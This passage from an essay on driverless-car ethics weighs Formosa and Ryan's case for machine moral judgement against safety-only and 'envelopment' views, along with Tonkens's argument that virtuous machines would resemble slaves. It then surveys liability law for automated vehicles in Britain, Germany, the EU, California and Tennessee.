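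The main dispute is whether safety is enough. According to Formosa and Ryan, critics argue that a lift door can hurt people, but the remedy is a sensor rather than a conscience. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety can't settle every case. Safety requires a robot not to push you into a river, but it doesn't require the robot to pull you out. One person's safety can also conflict with another's, or with a different value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

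The van case is a conflict of this last kind. Stopping would be safest, but everyone agrees that the car should eventually get past. Somebody therefore has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a small risk to a child. This is a moral decision, but engineers and regulators can make most of it in advance, which favours the critics. They can't list every hedge, skip and ice-cream van in advance, so the car has to recognise where their decision applies.

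The critics would restrict where a machine works. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this creates no moral problem because all it can do is play Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for instance, washes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone. For cars, the box would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people everywhere else with human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that an animal or a person could still get into the zone. Keeping driverless taxis on mapped streets and off freeways is partial envelopment, and it means they need less judgement. It doesn't help with the van, which is on the kind of street where the taxis work.

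Ryan Tonkens argues that creating virtuous machines violates some of virtue ethics' own principles, so a virtuous person would not do it. Formosa and Ryan interpret this as a version of the worry about slavery. Engineers want virtuous machines in order to use them as drivers, carers or soldiers. If a machine really had the virtues, it would be a moral agent, and a just person doesn't create a moral agent merely to have it work for her. Engineers would therefore act worse the closer they came to succeeding.

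Formosa and Ryan reply that simple machines, including a car that applies a crude moral rule, have no important moral status, so using them doesn't wrong them. They argue that the danger of mistreating conscious machines is a reason to treat them well, not a reason against making them, just as the danger of mistreating babies is not a reason against having them. The reply about simple machines seems right, and it applies to cars with functional virtue. The comparison with babies is weaker, because a couple who had a child to get an unpaid driver would already have done something wrong, however kindly they treated him. So Tonkens's argument still counts against building cars with full virtue. If a car could properly be blamed for the child's broken leg, its makers would have no right to put it to work without its consent.

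### Who answers for the car in law

The law can make something a legal person without deciding whether it has a mind, as it does with corporations. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, argues that most legal systems could grant robots this status but that none should at present. A corporation's decisions ultimately lead back to people. If a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay, even though the car owns nothing. Chesterman would rather strengthen existing rules on liability, oversight and insurance.

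Current law mostly takes that approach. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, which answers to regulators for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat can't normally be prosecuted for what the car does while driving itself. The government has said it intends to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

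In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes even without being at fault, including when the vehicle is automated. Since 2021, German law has required driverless vehicles to have a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate them remotely. Victims can also sue the manufacturer for a defective product. A new EU directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, counts software as a product.

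California leaves compensation largely to the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, and requires makers of driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Traffic offences were harder to deal with. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 allows officers to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance.

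Tennessee comes closest to treating the machine as a responsible party. Its 2017 law counts an automated driving system as the driver for liability purposes when the system is fully engaged and used properly. This mainly protects the vehicle's owner, who was not driving. The system has no money, so the child's family would still have to sue a person or a company.
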